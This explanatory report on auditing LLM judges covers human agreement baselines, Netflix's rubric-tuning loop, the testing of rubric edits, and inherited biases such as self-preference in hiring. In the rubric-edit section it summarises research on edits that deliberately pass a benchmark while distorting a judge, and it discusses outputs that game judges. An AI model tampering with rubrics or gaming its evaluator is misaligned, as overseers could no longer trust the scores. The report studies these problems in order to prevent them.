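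To interpret how often a judge agrees with people, an auditor needs to know how often people agree with each other. A judge that agrees with a physician on 75% of cases is doing badly if two physicians agree on 95%, but about as well as anyone could expect if they agree on 76%. Scoring each person against the majority of a group that includes them is slightly unfair to the judge, because each person's own vote counts toward that majority.

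Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) avoid this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which asks whether the judge could stand in for one of the raters:

1. At least three people label the same items. A set of 50 to 100 can be enough.
2. The auditor sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person better matches the labels of the others.
3. The auditor counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
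4. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
5. The auditor repeats this for each person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The test suits scores and labels where no single answer is plainly right, and it needs few items. However, an unweighted version has the same weakness as raw agreement. Suppose 5% of items are bad and all the human raters spot them. A judge that passes everything does at least as well as the excluded person on 95% of items, while the person does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge's 95% only has to exceed 80%, so the judge passes the test without catching any bad items. An auditor who cares about rare failures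 would have to run the test on a sample with many more bad items, or report fail-recall as well.

Careless raters make this test easier to pass, as they do with Netflix's acceptance band, because the judge only has to agree with the group about as well as the raters do.

### RAND's comparison with experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared AI judges with experts on four sets of open-ended work. One set was school essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12. The other three came from AI systems: answers about designing bacteria, responses to harmful requests, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models each scored the work using several methods. The simplest method gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for a score.

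The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the expert score, adjusted for the length of each scale so that 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 with the simple method did well against the alternatives:

| Work scored | Items | GPT-4.1 | Comparison judge | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 235 | 0.134 | 0.286 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 48 | 0.120 | – | 0.187 |
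| Responses to harmful requests | 596 | 0.098 | 0.346 | – |
| DNA-ordering logs | 70 | 0.038 | 0.129 | – |

The comparison judges were Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, and, for the DNA logs, the small model GPT-4.1 nano. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error of 0.134 means its scores were typically less than one point from the experts' on a six-point scale.

The comparison with people is weaker than the table suggests. Three administrative assistants scored 47 essays each, and three research assistants scored the biology answers. After Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 led by 3 points on the essays, which was statistically significant, and by 1.5 points on the biology answers, which was not. They call this part of the study a small, preliminary pilot, yet they recommend that judges replace or support non-expert graders in large evaluations.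 Cost explains some of the appeal, since they estimate that the judge was more than a thousand times cheaper. The result is less relevant to schools, where the alternative to a judge is usually a trained marker.

Average distance can also hide a grader that gives nearly everything the same score. After one automatic method rewrote the prompts, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA logs, 0.188, and identical statistics when compared with the baseline. The most likely explanation is that all four gave nearly every log the same score. Such a grader can't tell good work from bad, but 0.188 doesn't look alarming next to the study's other figures. Reporting a chance-corrected measure as well, or the error of a grader that always gives the average score, would expose the problem.

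The models in the study are now several generations old, and Dev and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the expert scores may already hide any further improvement on these tests.

### Does the verdict follow the rubric?

A judge can agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the written criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a statistical model that tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and interactions. Whatever the better version could not predict, they counted as unexplained:

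| Judge | Share of the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

Some of this is consistent with the rubric, which required the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for each subject. A judge that put correctness first for a mathematics problem and style first for a poem would be following its instructions, but a single set of weights for all 500 requests would fail to predict its verdicts. This is unlikely to explain a figure near 90%. All four judges also had the same instructions, so the gap between the best and the worst probably reflects a real difference in how they worked.

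A low figure doesn't prove that a judge followed its criteria either. Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criteria ranked the competing models almost identically, with correlations above 0.93. Judges may have formed one general impression and scored all five criteria to match it. The criterion scores would then predict the verdict well but contain hardly any separate information about safety or style.

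All four judges are old or small by current standards, but an auditor can run the same test on any judge that returns both criterion scores and an overall score. If a school shows pupils their criterion scores to explain a grade, it should know whether those scores determined the grade. It can ensure that they do by calculating the grade from them with a fixed rule instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict. Netflix uses such a rule when it requires a line to pass three separate judges.

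### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing language-model judges, summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The first part is to run the judge several times on the same item and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges are inconsistent between runs, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking this consistency before interpreting any agreement with people. This order makes sense because a judge that can't reproduce its own verdicts can't reliably match anyone else's. Consistency isn't sufficient, though, since a judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent.

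The second part is to compare the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most items are good.

The third part is to use several judges. Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. It also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and comparing their scores.

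The evidence for separate evaluators is mixed. When Dev and colleagues split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 0.098 to 0.235. The weights came from artificial examples, which may have caused some of the increase. On the biology answers, checking one listed item at a time cut the error of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.263 to 0.155, but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. Splitting still makes it easier to see why an item failed, so it may be worth a small loss of accuracy. A team should measure that loss on its own items before accepting it.

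According to Lagonsin, Google says that comparing models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when scoring gets worse. Teams can detect a change in one model this way if the other stays the same, but they will miss mistakes that both models make, and models often make the same mistakes.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these measures treat the human label as correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the people who label them overlook 20 because the errors sound plausible. A perfect judge marks all 100 as bad. Measured against the labels, it seems to have wrongly marked 20 good answers as bad, and its kappa is 0.88. A second judge that overlooks only the same 20 answers gets a kappa of 1. An organisation that chose between them by their agreement with the labels would pick the worse judge.

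Sometimes the reference labels aren't human. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 sets of files. Experts scored 15, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model. Chrome for Developers suggests a milder shortcut, in which a model drafts the labels and experts correct them. This is faster, but an expert who starts from a plausible wrong label may leave it in place, and a judge built on a similar model will then agree with it.

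The choice of items to label can also distort the result. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that people with little time tend to review fluent or important outputs and leave weak or ambiguous ones unread. The reference set then contains few of the rejected items needed to measure fail-recall.

To avoid human bias, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) test judges without human labels. Their test suite, SAGE, checks whether a judge keeps the same preference when it is given the same pair of answers again, and whether its preferences form a consistent order, so that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge that fails these checks is flawed whatever people think of the answers, but one that passes could still be consistently wrong, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

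A more direct check is to have another expert review the items on which the judge and the labels disagree, without being told which verdict came from whom. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the expert would re-examine the 20 disputed answers and could find them bad, which would clear the perfect judge. The check would not expose the second judge, which has no disagreements to review. To find errors that the judge and the labellers share, the expert also has to re-examine a random sample of the items on which they agree.

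## How does human review improve a judge's rubric, and when does an edit make it worse?

When a judge and its human reviewers keep disagreeing, the rubric is often the cause, so someone edits it. The edit may bring the judge's decisions closer to the reviewers', but it may also fix the cases that prompted it while making the judge worse on others that nobody checked. The Netflix judge described by Kong and colleagues is a useful example because people both supply the material for each edit and decide whether it goes live.

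### How Netflix tunes a rubric

Netflix's writing experts define the criteria and write the guidelines for human raters, which also serve as the judge's first rubric. To test and tune it, Netflix collected about 900 lines with human labels. Experts wrote some to contain a known fault, a model wrote others to sit close to the border between pass and fail, and the rest came from the system that generates the real lines.

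When raters failed a line, they wrote down why. About 54% of the 900 lines failed, a far higher share than in the system's normal output. That provides enough bad lines for tuning, but results on this set don't show how many bad lines would reach members.

Netflix then tunes a separate rubric for each of its three must-have criteria:

1. The judge grades the lines with the current rubric and gives a label and a reason for each.
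2. A meta-judge, meaning a model that checks another judge's work, looks at the lines that both the judge and the human failed. It compares their reasons.
3. Another model receives the judge's mistakes and rewrites the rubric. The mistakes include wrong labels and also correct rejections with the wrong reason.
4. The loop repeats until every measure is high enough or it reaches a set limit. Netflix keeps the version that scored best on lines held back for validation.

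Suppose a human rater fails a line because it calls a bleak thriller "heartwarming", but the judge fails it for being too long. The judge's label is right, but the generating model revises based on the judge's reason, so it will shorten the line and keep the false description.

The score that decides which version wins is

score = 3 × fail-recall + pass-recall + agreement on reasons

Agreement on reasons is the share of all human-failed lines that the judge also fails for a matching reason. A perfect rubric would score 5. If a judge grades 100 bad lines and 100 good ones, fails 90 of the bad ones (72 for the right reason) and passes 85 of the good ones, it scores (3 × 0.90) + 0.85 + 0.72 = 4.27. Catching one more bad line for the right reason adds 0.04, because the line counts towards both fail-recall and agreement on reasons. Wrongly failing one more good line lowers the score by only 0.01.

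These weights have a larger effect when bad lines are rare. An edit that raises fail-recall and agreement on reasons by 2 points each, but lowers pass-recall by 6 points, improves the score by 0.02. Among 1,000 lines of which 50 are bad, it would catch one more bad line and reject 57 more good ones. Netflix can accept that because the model can generate another line. An employer that used the same weights would reject 57 more suitable applicants to screen out one more unsuitable one.

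### Do the written reasons help?

Kong and colleagues compared this method with an identical loop in which the rewriting model saw only the wrong labels. They ran both eight times on each criterion, dividing the lines differently each time, and measured the change from the original rubric on lines that neither loop had used:

| Criterion | Tuning on labels only | Tuning on labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
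| First | Less improvement in fail-recall | More improvement in fail-recall, but lower pass-recall |
| Second | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Third | Almost no change | Better fail-recall and agreement on reasons, slightly better pass-recall |

On the third criterion, every rewrite based on labels alone sharply lowered fail-recall, so the loop kept the original rubric. On the second, the original rubric was already close to the best possible result, so neither method could improve it much. A team should therefore check how much room a rubric has for improvement before it pays raters to write reasons. The eight runs reshuffled the same 900 lines, so they rule out a lucky split but can't show that the method would work on another company's data. Netflix also didn't compare the method with other general-purpose ways of rewriting prompts.

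The comparison depends on the meta-judge, which Netflix checked against trained raters on 300 pairs of reasons. It matched them 98.6% of the time, but if nearly all the pairs agreed, a meta-judge that always answered "agree" would also do well. Kong and colleagues don't report how many pairs the raters considered mismatched, though they do point out that comparing two reasons is easier than judging a line. The judge and the meta-judge also belong to the same model family, so they may make related errors.

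Comparing the judge's reason with a human one is still much better than checking whether the reason fits the judge's own verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human verdicts and human reasons for each pair. The judges could give reasons that fully supported their own verdicts even when people had reached a different verdict. Asking for reasons also didn't consistently bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's. Netflix's check avoids this problem for rejected lines, but it doesn't catch a judge that passes a good line for a bad reason.

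### The weekly audit

A judge's agreement with human reviewers can fall after launch as the catalogue changes, which is known as judge drift. During its experiments, Netflix had people review about 300 lines a week. The sample favoured newer titles and contained fixed shares of lines shown to members unrevised, lines shown after revision, and lines the system dropped. Reviewing the dropped lines reveals good work that the judge rejected. Reviewing the revised lines can show whether the generating model fixed the fault or only produced wording that passed the judge.

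Netflix scores the judge and at least three raters against the raters' majority verdict, and the alert mentioned earlier goes off unless

judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

The rule applies separately to fail-recall, pass-recall and agreement on reasons, and Netflix repeats it on new titles alone. These invented figures show how much disagreement between the raters loosens it:

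| Week | Fail-recall of three raters | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest fail-recall without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy lines | 95%, 93%, 91% | 93% | 2 points | 89% |
| Harder lines | 93%, 86%, 79% | 86% | 7 points | 72% |
| Easy lines, one careless rater | 95%, 93%, 70% | 86% | 14 points | 58% |

The careless rater in the last row lowers the minimum more than the harder lines do, and a judge that missed two in five bad lines would not trigger an alert. The rule can also be too strict. If all three raters agree on everything, the minimum is 100%, and a single mistake by the judge triggers an alert. Adding a fixed minimum alongside the moving one would address the problem of the careless rater, as would separately checking any rater whose ratings are far from the others'.

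An alert starts a new round of tuning. A person has to approve the resulting rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one so it can switch back.

Netflix has tried the automatic response only offline. In a five-week test involving tens of millions of members, the judge stayed above the minimum on every measure, including on new titles, so nothing triggered re-tuning. All of Netflix's evidence comes from experiments that lasted months, but the changes the audit is looking for may take years. Members who saw the lines started watching something in slightly more of their sessions (0.3%), but the comparison group saw no lines at all, so the test can't show how much the judge contributed.

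### Faults that the agreement figures miss

The weekly reviewers were more useful for finding gaps in the rubric than for detecting drift. Besides the confusing lines mentioned earlier, they noticed that whether some lines were acceptable depended on how confidently the model had phrased them. Other lines compared two stand-up specials that shared the same catalogue tags but came from very different cultural settings. None of these patterns necessarily lowered agreement. When a pattern recurred, the experts revised the guidelines and Netflix re-tuned the affected judges.

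Since the raters and the judge work from the same guidelines, one revision updates both. But a mistake in the guidelines leads both to the same wrong verdict, which counts as agreement. To find such a mistake, a reviewer has to ask whether the line is good as well as whether it meets the guidelines.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) describes a similar experience at the delivery company DoorDash. Raters had to score how relevant a restaurant was to a search such as "healthy cheap tacos" on a four-level scale that nobody had defined. When staff from several teams reviewed 35 cases, they decided that the human rating was wrong in 19. For example, raters had given full marks to a vegan burger-and-fries restaurant for "healthy vegan". The 35 cases are too few to estimate how often the raters were wrong, but they show that raters were filling gaps in the rubric with their own assumptions.

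DoorDash replaced the scale with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant serves tacos or a close equivalent and whether it has anything under $12. Miao and Song report that raters and judges then differed much less, though they give no figure. The new rubric still had faults. It required a rating of 4.7 for "top rated", so the judge rejected restaurants rated 4.69, which the app shows to customers as 4.7. For "surprise me with something new", it counted a customer's regular restaurants as good results because the cuisine matched. More labels under the same rubric would only have confirmed that the judge was following it.

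### The same edit can help one judge and hurt another

Adding examples and context to a rubric can increase one judge's agreement with humans and reduce another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested these additions on school essays with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured how closely a judge's ranking of the essays matched a human's, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated. For word choice on one of the essay tasks, the additions raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51, and both changes were statistically significant.

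The layout of the questions mattered even more. When GPT-4o checked whether chatbots had followed instructions, its agreement with people was 0.17 when one prompt contained all the yes-or-no questions and 0.46 when each question had its own prompt. With all the questions in one prompt, the model was strongly biased towards "yes". Asking for a single overall score raised agreement slightly further, to 0.54. An edit that worked on one model therefore needs to be tested again when the model changes.

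Even an edit that preserves a rubric's meaning can change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models judge whether AI agents had acted safely under a written policy, before and after rewording it. Three people confirmed that each new version meant the same. Because a judge may change its verdict when it sees the same prompt again, the researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted it. This removed most of the apparent effect for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording but also changed 6.8% when the prompt stayed the same.

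DeepSeek-V3.2 was more sensitive. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of its verdicts, on top of those that change on a repeat run with the same policy. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after rewording than on a repeat run, so this problem may shrink with better models. Edits to the standard itself will still change many verdicts, as they should. When Weng and colleagues made the policy more lenient, the five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe.

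A cheaper alternative to collecting human labels is to have a model clarify the rubric clauses on which several AI judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies and fixed their hypotheses in advance. On 320 news summaries, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

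Han and Kim also had the model rewrite the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after these edits than after the targeted ones, although each difference could be due to chance. On the summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses led the judges to interpret them the same way, but the process used no information about how the experts interpreted them. Netflix's loop gets that information from the raters' labels and reasons.

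### An edit can pass its test and fail in use

Teams usually approve a rubric by checking it on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known human verdicts. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that an edit can do well on the benchmark while moving the judge's preferences away from people's on the items where the judge will be used. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. In their worst case, the judge had to pick the less harmful of two answers:

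| Items | Accuracy with original rubric | Accuracy with edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Items from the intended use | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Someone who looked only at the benchmark would have seen a 2-point improvement and approved the change, but accuracy on the items that mattered fell by 27.9 points, to little better than a coin toss.

Ordinary editing is unlikely to do this much damage, because Ding and colleagues deliberately looked for harmful edits. When they tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, accuracy elsewhere fell by at most 4.7 points across 12 comparisons and rose in four of them, once by 8.1 points. The extreme case is still a good test of an approval process, and the usual safeguards did badly on it. Checking the edit on a second benchmark did not reduce the 27.9-point loss, though it reduced smaller losses in the three other settings. Taking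 the majority verdict of three judges only reduced the loss to 25.7 points. Careful reading would not have helped much either, because human readers who compared the two rubrics blind tended to prefer the edited one.

*When Rubrics Backfire*, a summary of the same finding, points out that a model trained on the judge's verdicts takes on the altered preferences. Restoring the old rubric doesn't fix that model.

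A milder version of the problem also occurs in everyday work. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score how faithfully a text reported the data it was based on. They tuned the instructions with one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 540 texts that they had scored by hand. Its kappa was 0.56 on those texts but only 0.35 on 108 fresh ones. Kimi K3, which was not used in the tuning, had a kappa of 0.71 on both sets with the same instructions. With only 108 fresh texts, the exact size of DeepSeek's drop is uncertain, but its kappa on the tuning set was clearly too high.

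DeepSeek's overall agreement also didn't show its bias against texts based on deliberately false data. The judges were supposed to check only whether each text matched its source data. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek scored texts based on false data 0.18 points lower than texts based on true data, while Kimi's gap was 0.05. The researchers could easily have blamed DeepSeek's larger gap on the models that wrote the texts.

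### Four ways to audit a rubric

All of these edits improved one measure and left another unchanged or worse. PReMISE, the Amazon framework by Roy and colleagues, therefore audits a rubric in four ways:

- **Structure:** does each criterion cover one thing that a judge can check from the text, and does it make clear when it applies?
- **Reliability:** do different judges, repeated runs and reworded versions give the same results?
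- **Preference fit:** does the rubric help the judge choose the answers that people preferred?
- **Robustness:** how often can an answer score highly while violating the purpose of a criterion?

Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from six methods, including their own, and no method did best on every measure. The table shows some of the results. Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric are earlier methods that derive criteria from human preferences, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts in which an answer got a high score despite violating the criterion's purpose.

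| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired for robustness | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, repaired for preference fit | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |

Judges using the Inverse CAI rubric agreed with each other well but were the easiest to fool, while judges using Auto-Rubric agreed less well but were harder to fool. An organisation that checked only whether its judges agreed would have chosen Inverse CAI, which was the wrong choice if it cared about gaming.

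Roy and colleagues improved preference fit by dropping criteria that didn't reliably favour the answers people had preferred. They improved robustness by having a model rewrite criteria, for example by capping the score or stating what not to reward. They accepted a rewrite only if the fool rate fell and the judges' agreement held up on separate data. The robustness repair did not improve accuracy. On one dataset, the preference repair also reduced the share of criteria that applied to a typical request from 58% to 34%.

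AI models did nearly all the work in this audit, including deciding which high scores counted as fooling the judge. When three people checked those decisions, a majority vote confirmed 72.7% of the cases the model had flagged, so the fool rates are more useful for comparing rubrics than as absolute figures. A smaller judge did worse with the rubric repaired for preference fit than with no rubric.

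Matching people's preferences is also the wrong goal for some rubrics. Roy and colleagues exclude rules that should override those preferences, such as safety limits. Hiring calls for the same caution, because a rubric that closely predicts an employer's past choices may repeat the unfairness in them.

### A procedure for changing a rubric

None of these studies tested a complete approval process, but their results support most of the steps one would need.

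The person proposing an edit should first write down whether it changes the standard or only the wording. If the standard changes, people have to relabel the affected items, because the existing labels reflect the old rule. If only the wording changes, switching to the new rubric should not change many more verdicts than running the old one twice does.

The organisation then runs both versions on fresh items from the setting where it uses the judge. Someone other than the editor should choose these items, and nobody should have used them for tuning. People don't need to label all of them to see which version is more accurate, because wherever the two versions give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose there are 2,000 items, and the verdict changes on 120. People label those 120 without knowing which version said what:

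| Change in verdict | New version right | Old version right |
|---|---|---|
| From pass to fail | 45 bad items caught | 25 good items wrongly failed |
| From fail to pass | 30 good items cleared | 20 bad items missed |

The new version is right on 75 and wrong on 45, a net gain of 30 items, or 1.5 points, with a standard error of about half a point. The gain comes from catching 25 more bad items and wrongly failing five fewer good ones, as the table shows. People still have to check a random sample of the unchanged verdicts to find errors that both versions make.

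The next step is to check the results by subgroup. Mikhailov and colleagues found large differences between languages and between criteria that the overall scores didn't reflect, and Netflix checks new titles separately for a similar reason. Suppose the 2,000 items are job applications, and 200 of them come from people writing in a second language. If the edit corrects three verdicts in this group and makes 13 others wrong, the judge becomes 5 points less accurate for them. Overall accuracy still rises because the judge becomes 2.2 points more accurate for everyone else. With only 16 changed verdicts, an organisation might want to test more items from that group before deciding, but it shouldn't approve the edit based on the overall result alone.

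Whoever approves an edit should see examples of the verdicts it changed as well as the new text, because a rubric that reads better can still produce worse verdicts. The record should name the approver and the editor, and include both versions of the rubric, the reason for the change and the test results. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that also lists the exact model, its settings, the number of repeat runs and the audit date. They found that the ranking of judges changed when they switched policies, so a card is valid only for the policy used in its tests.

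DoorDash labels every result with the version of the rubric that produced it. Miao and Song say this keeps old and new figures comparable, but the label only shows which figures to compare with care. To compare quality before and after an edit, DoorDash would have to run both versions on the same searches.

Labelling each verdict with its rubric version is more valuable when the judge scores people. If an edit turns out to be harmful, switching back to the old rubric protects later applicants but does not reverse earlier rejections. The labels let the organisation find everyone it judged under the faulty rubric and assess them again.

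## What biases do judges inherit, and how can an audit detect them?

Even with a well-tested rubric, a judge model has preferences that nobody wrote down. An inherited bias is a systematic error that a judge picks up from its training text, base model, human labels or rubric. Unlike random mistakes, which tend to even out over many items, an inherited bias keeps affecting the same people or kind of text.

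### Four routes into a judge

African American English, Chicano English and non-native English are probably under-represented in the text language models learn from, compared with standard American English, according to *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025). In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested preferred to continue a passage of African American English in standard English.

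Models also learn associations with names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States, using pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the older model reproduced a pattern in its training text and that developers later overcorrected for such patterns. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a model favours, or that an audit of an older model still applies to a newer one.

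A base model may also favour its own style, which is one source of self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it, and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

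Human labels carry the biases of the people who made them. Gao and colleagues recount a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with White names than for equally qualified applicants with Black names. An employer that tuned a judge to match decisions like these would be teaching it the same gap, but the experiment didn't measure how much of that bias a judge would pick up.

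Finally, a criterion can disadvantage a group without mentioning it. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, a teaching assistant wanted to subtract a point for every grammatical error. That rule could penalize "I ain't doing no dishes", which breaks the rules of standard English but follows those of African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models score tweets on traits such as sophistication and intelligence. Tweets in African American English received the lowest score for sophistication 2,576 more times than tweets in standard English did. A rubric that rewards "polished" or "professional" writing could have the same effect on job applicants. In such a case, the bias comes partly from the model, but the rubric makes it affect the result.

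### The hiring study

Many job applicants now write their résumés with the same kinds of model that employers use to screen applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They collected 2,245 résumés in 24 occupations from a résumé-building website, all written before chatbots were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. They then gave the same model only the two summaries, in random order, and had it choose the stronger candidate.

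The simplest measure of bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the applicant's. For eight of the nine models tested, this came to between 26% and 98%. But the model's summary might simply have been better written. Xu and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate what each model would choose if the two summaries matched in length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé:

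bias = chance of choosing its own summary − chance of choosing the applicant's

Six of the nine models had a bias between 67% and 82% on this measure. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary over the applicant's about 91% of the time. Mistral-7B and a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model had smaller biases, of 28% and 12%, and the smallest LLaMA model had none. Xu and colleagues also paid people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even when people had preferred the applicant's.

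The design may still exaggerate the bias, because a model that read the whole résumé could add facts that the applicant left for later sections. In one example, the applicant's summary describes customer service and fixing network problems. GPT-4o's version adds a degree, a second language and several previous jobs. A judge that sees only the summaries has a legitimate reason to prefer the fuller one.

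Xu and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment, in which the models only polished the applicant's own summary and were instructed not to add anything. Their regression results imply that GPT-4o's bias fell to about 49%, while GPT-4-turbo's barely changed, from 67% to about 63%. The bias is therefore real, but the main figure probably overstates it for some models.

Much of this self-preference also seems to be a preference for AI-written text in general. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own, but only by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over those of a large LLaMA model. An applicant who uses any good chatbot may therefore get most of the advantage, and those who lose out are mainly applicants who write without one.

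To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of hiring in each occupation. Each round had five candidates with two résumés each, one with the human summary and one with the judge's. The judge picked four of the ten résumés for interview, so an unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. The simulation assumes that half the résumés come from the employer's own model, but a real pool would contain text from many models.

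They also tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote between the judge and the two smallest LLaMA models, which had little or no self-preference:

| Judge | Bias with no remedy | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

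The vote looks like the better remedy, but part of its success may come from adding noise. The regression explained almost none of the smallest model's choices, as it would if the model were guessing. Two models choosing at random would outvote the judge on a quarter of the pairs, which alone would cut an 82% bias to 41%. They would also sometimes overrule the judge when it was right. An employer should check that such a panel still picks the better candidates before relying on it.

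### How much of this is really self-preference?

A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also thought its answers were the best. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2% of its rivals', which looks modest. Yet it still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues therefore hold the answer fixed and compare judges:

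self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's self-preference is three places. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference was 2.94 places.

Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent self-preference, since the judges in the main test showed it without seeing the names. Showing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric left it at about the same level (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions), so the wording of the criteria doesn't seem to be the cause.

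But this measure also counts ordinary mistakes. If a model has learned, wrongly, that a drug is safe, it will recommend the drug and then rank that recommendation too high for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by taking cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replacing that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge favours the substitute just as often, its preference comes from failing to recognise a bad answer rather than from authorship.

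Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On one set of multiple-choice questions, however, Llama-3.3-70B still gave its own wrong answers an average 65% chance of winning, 23 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after accounting for lenient scoring and the quality of what they judged.

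Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models, so their 10.4% figure may not hold for the models in the medical study. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physicians' review of the answers, so they can't yet say whether a model or its rivals ranked that model's answers more accurately.

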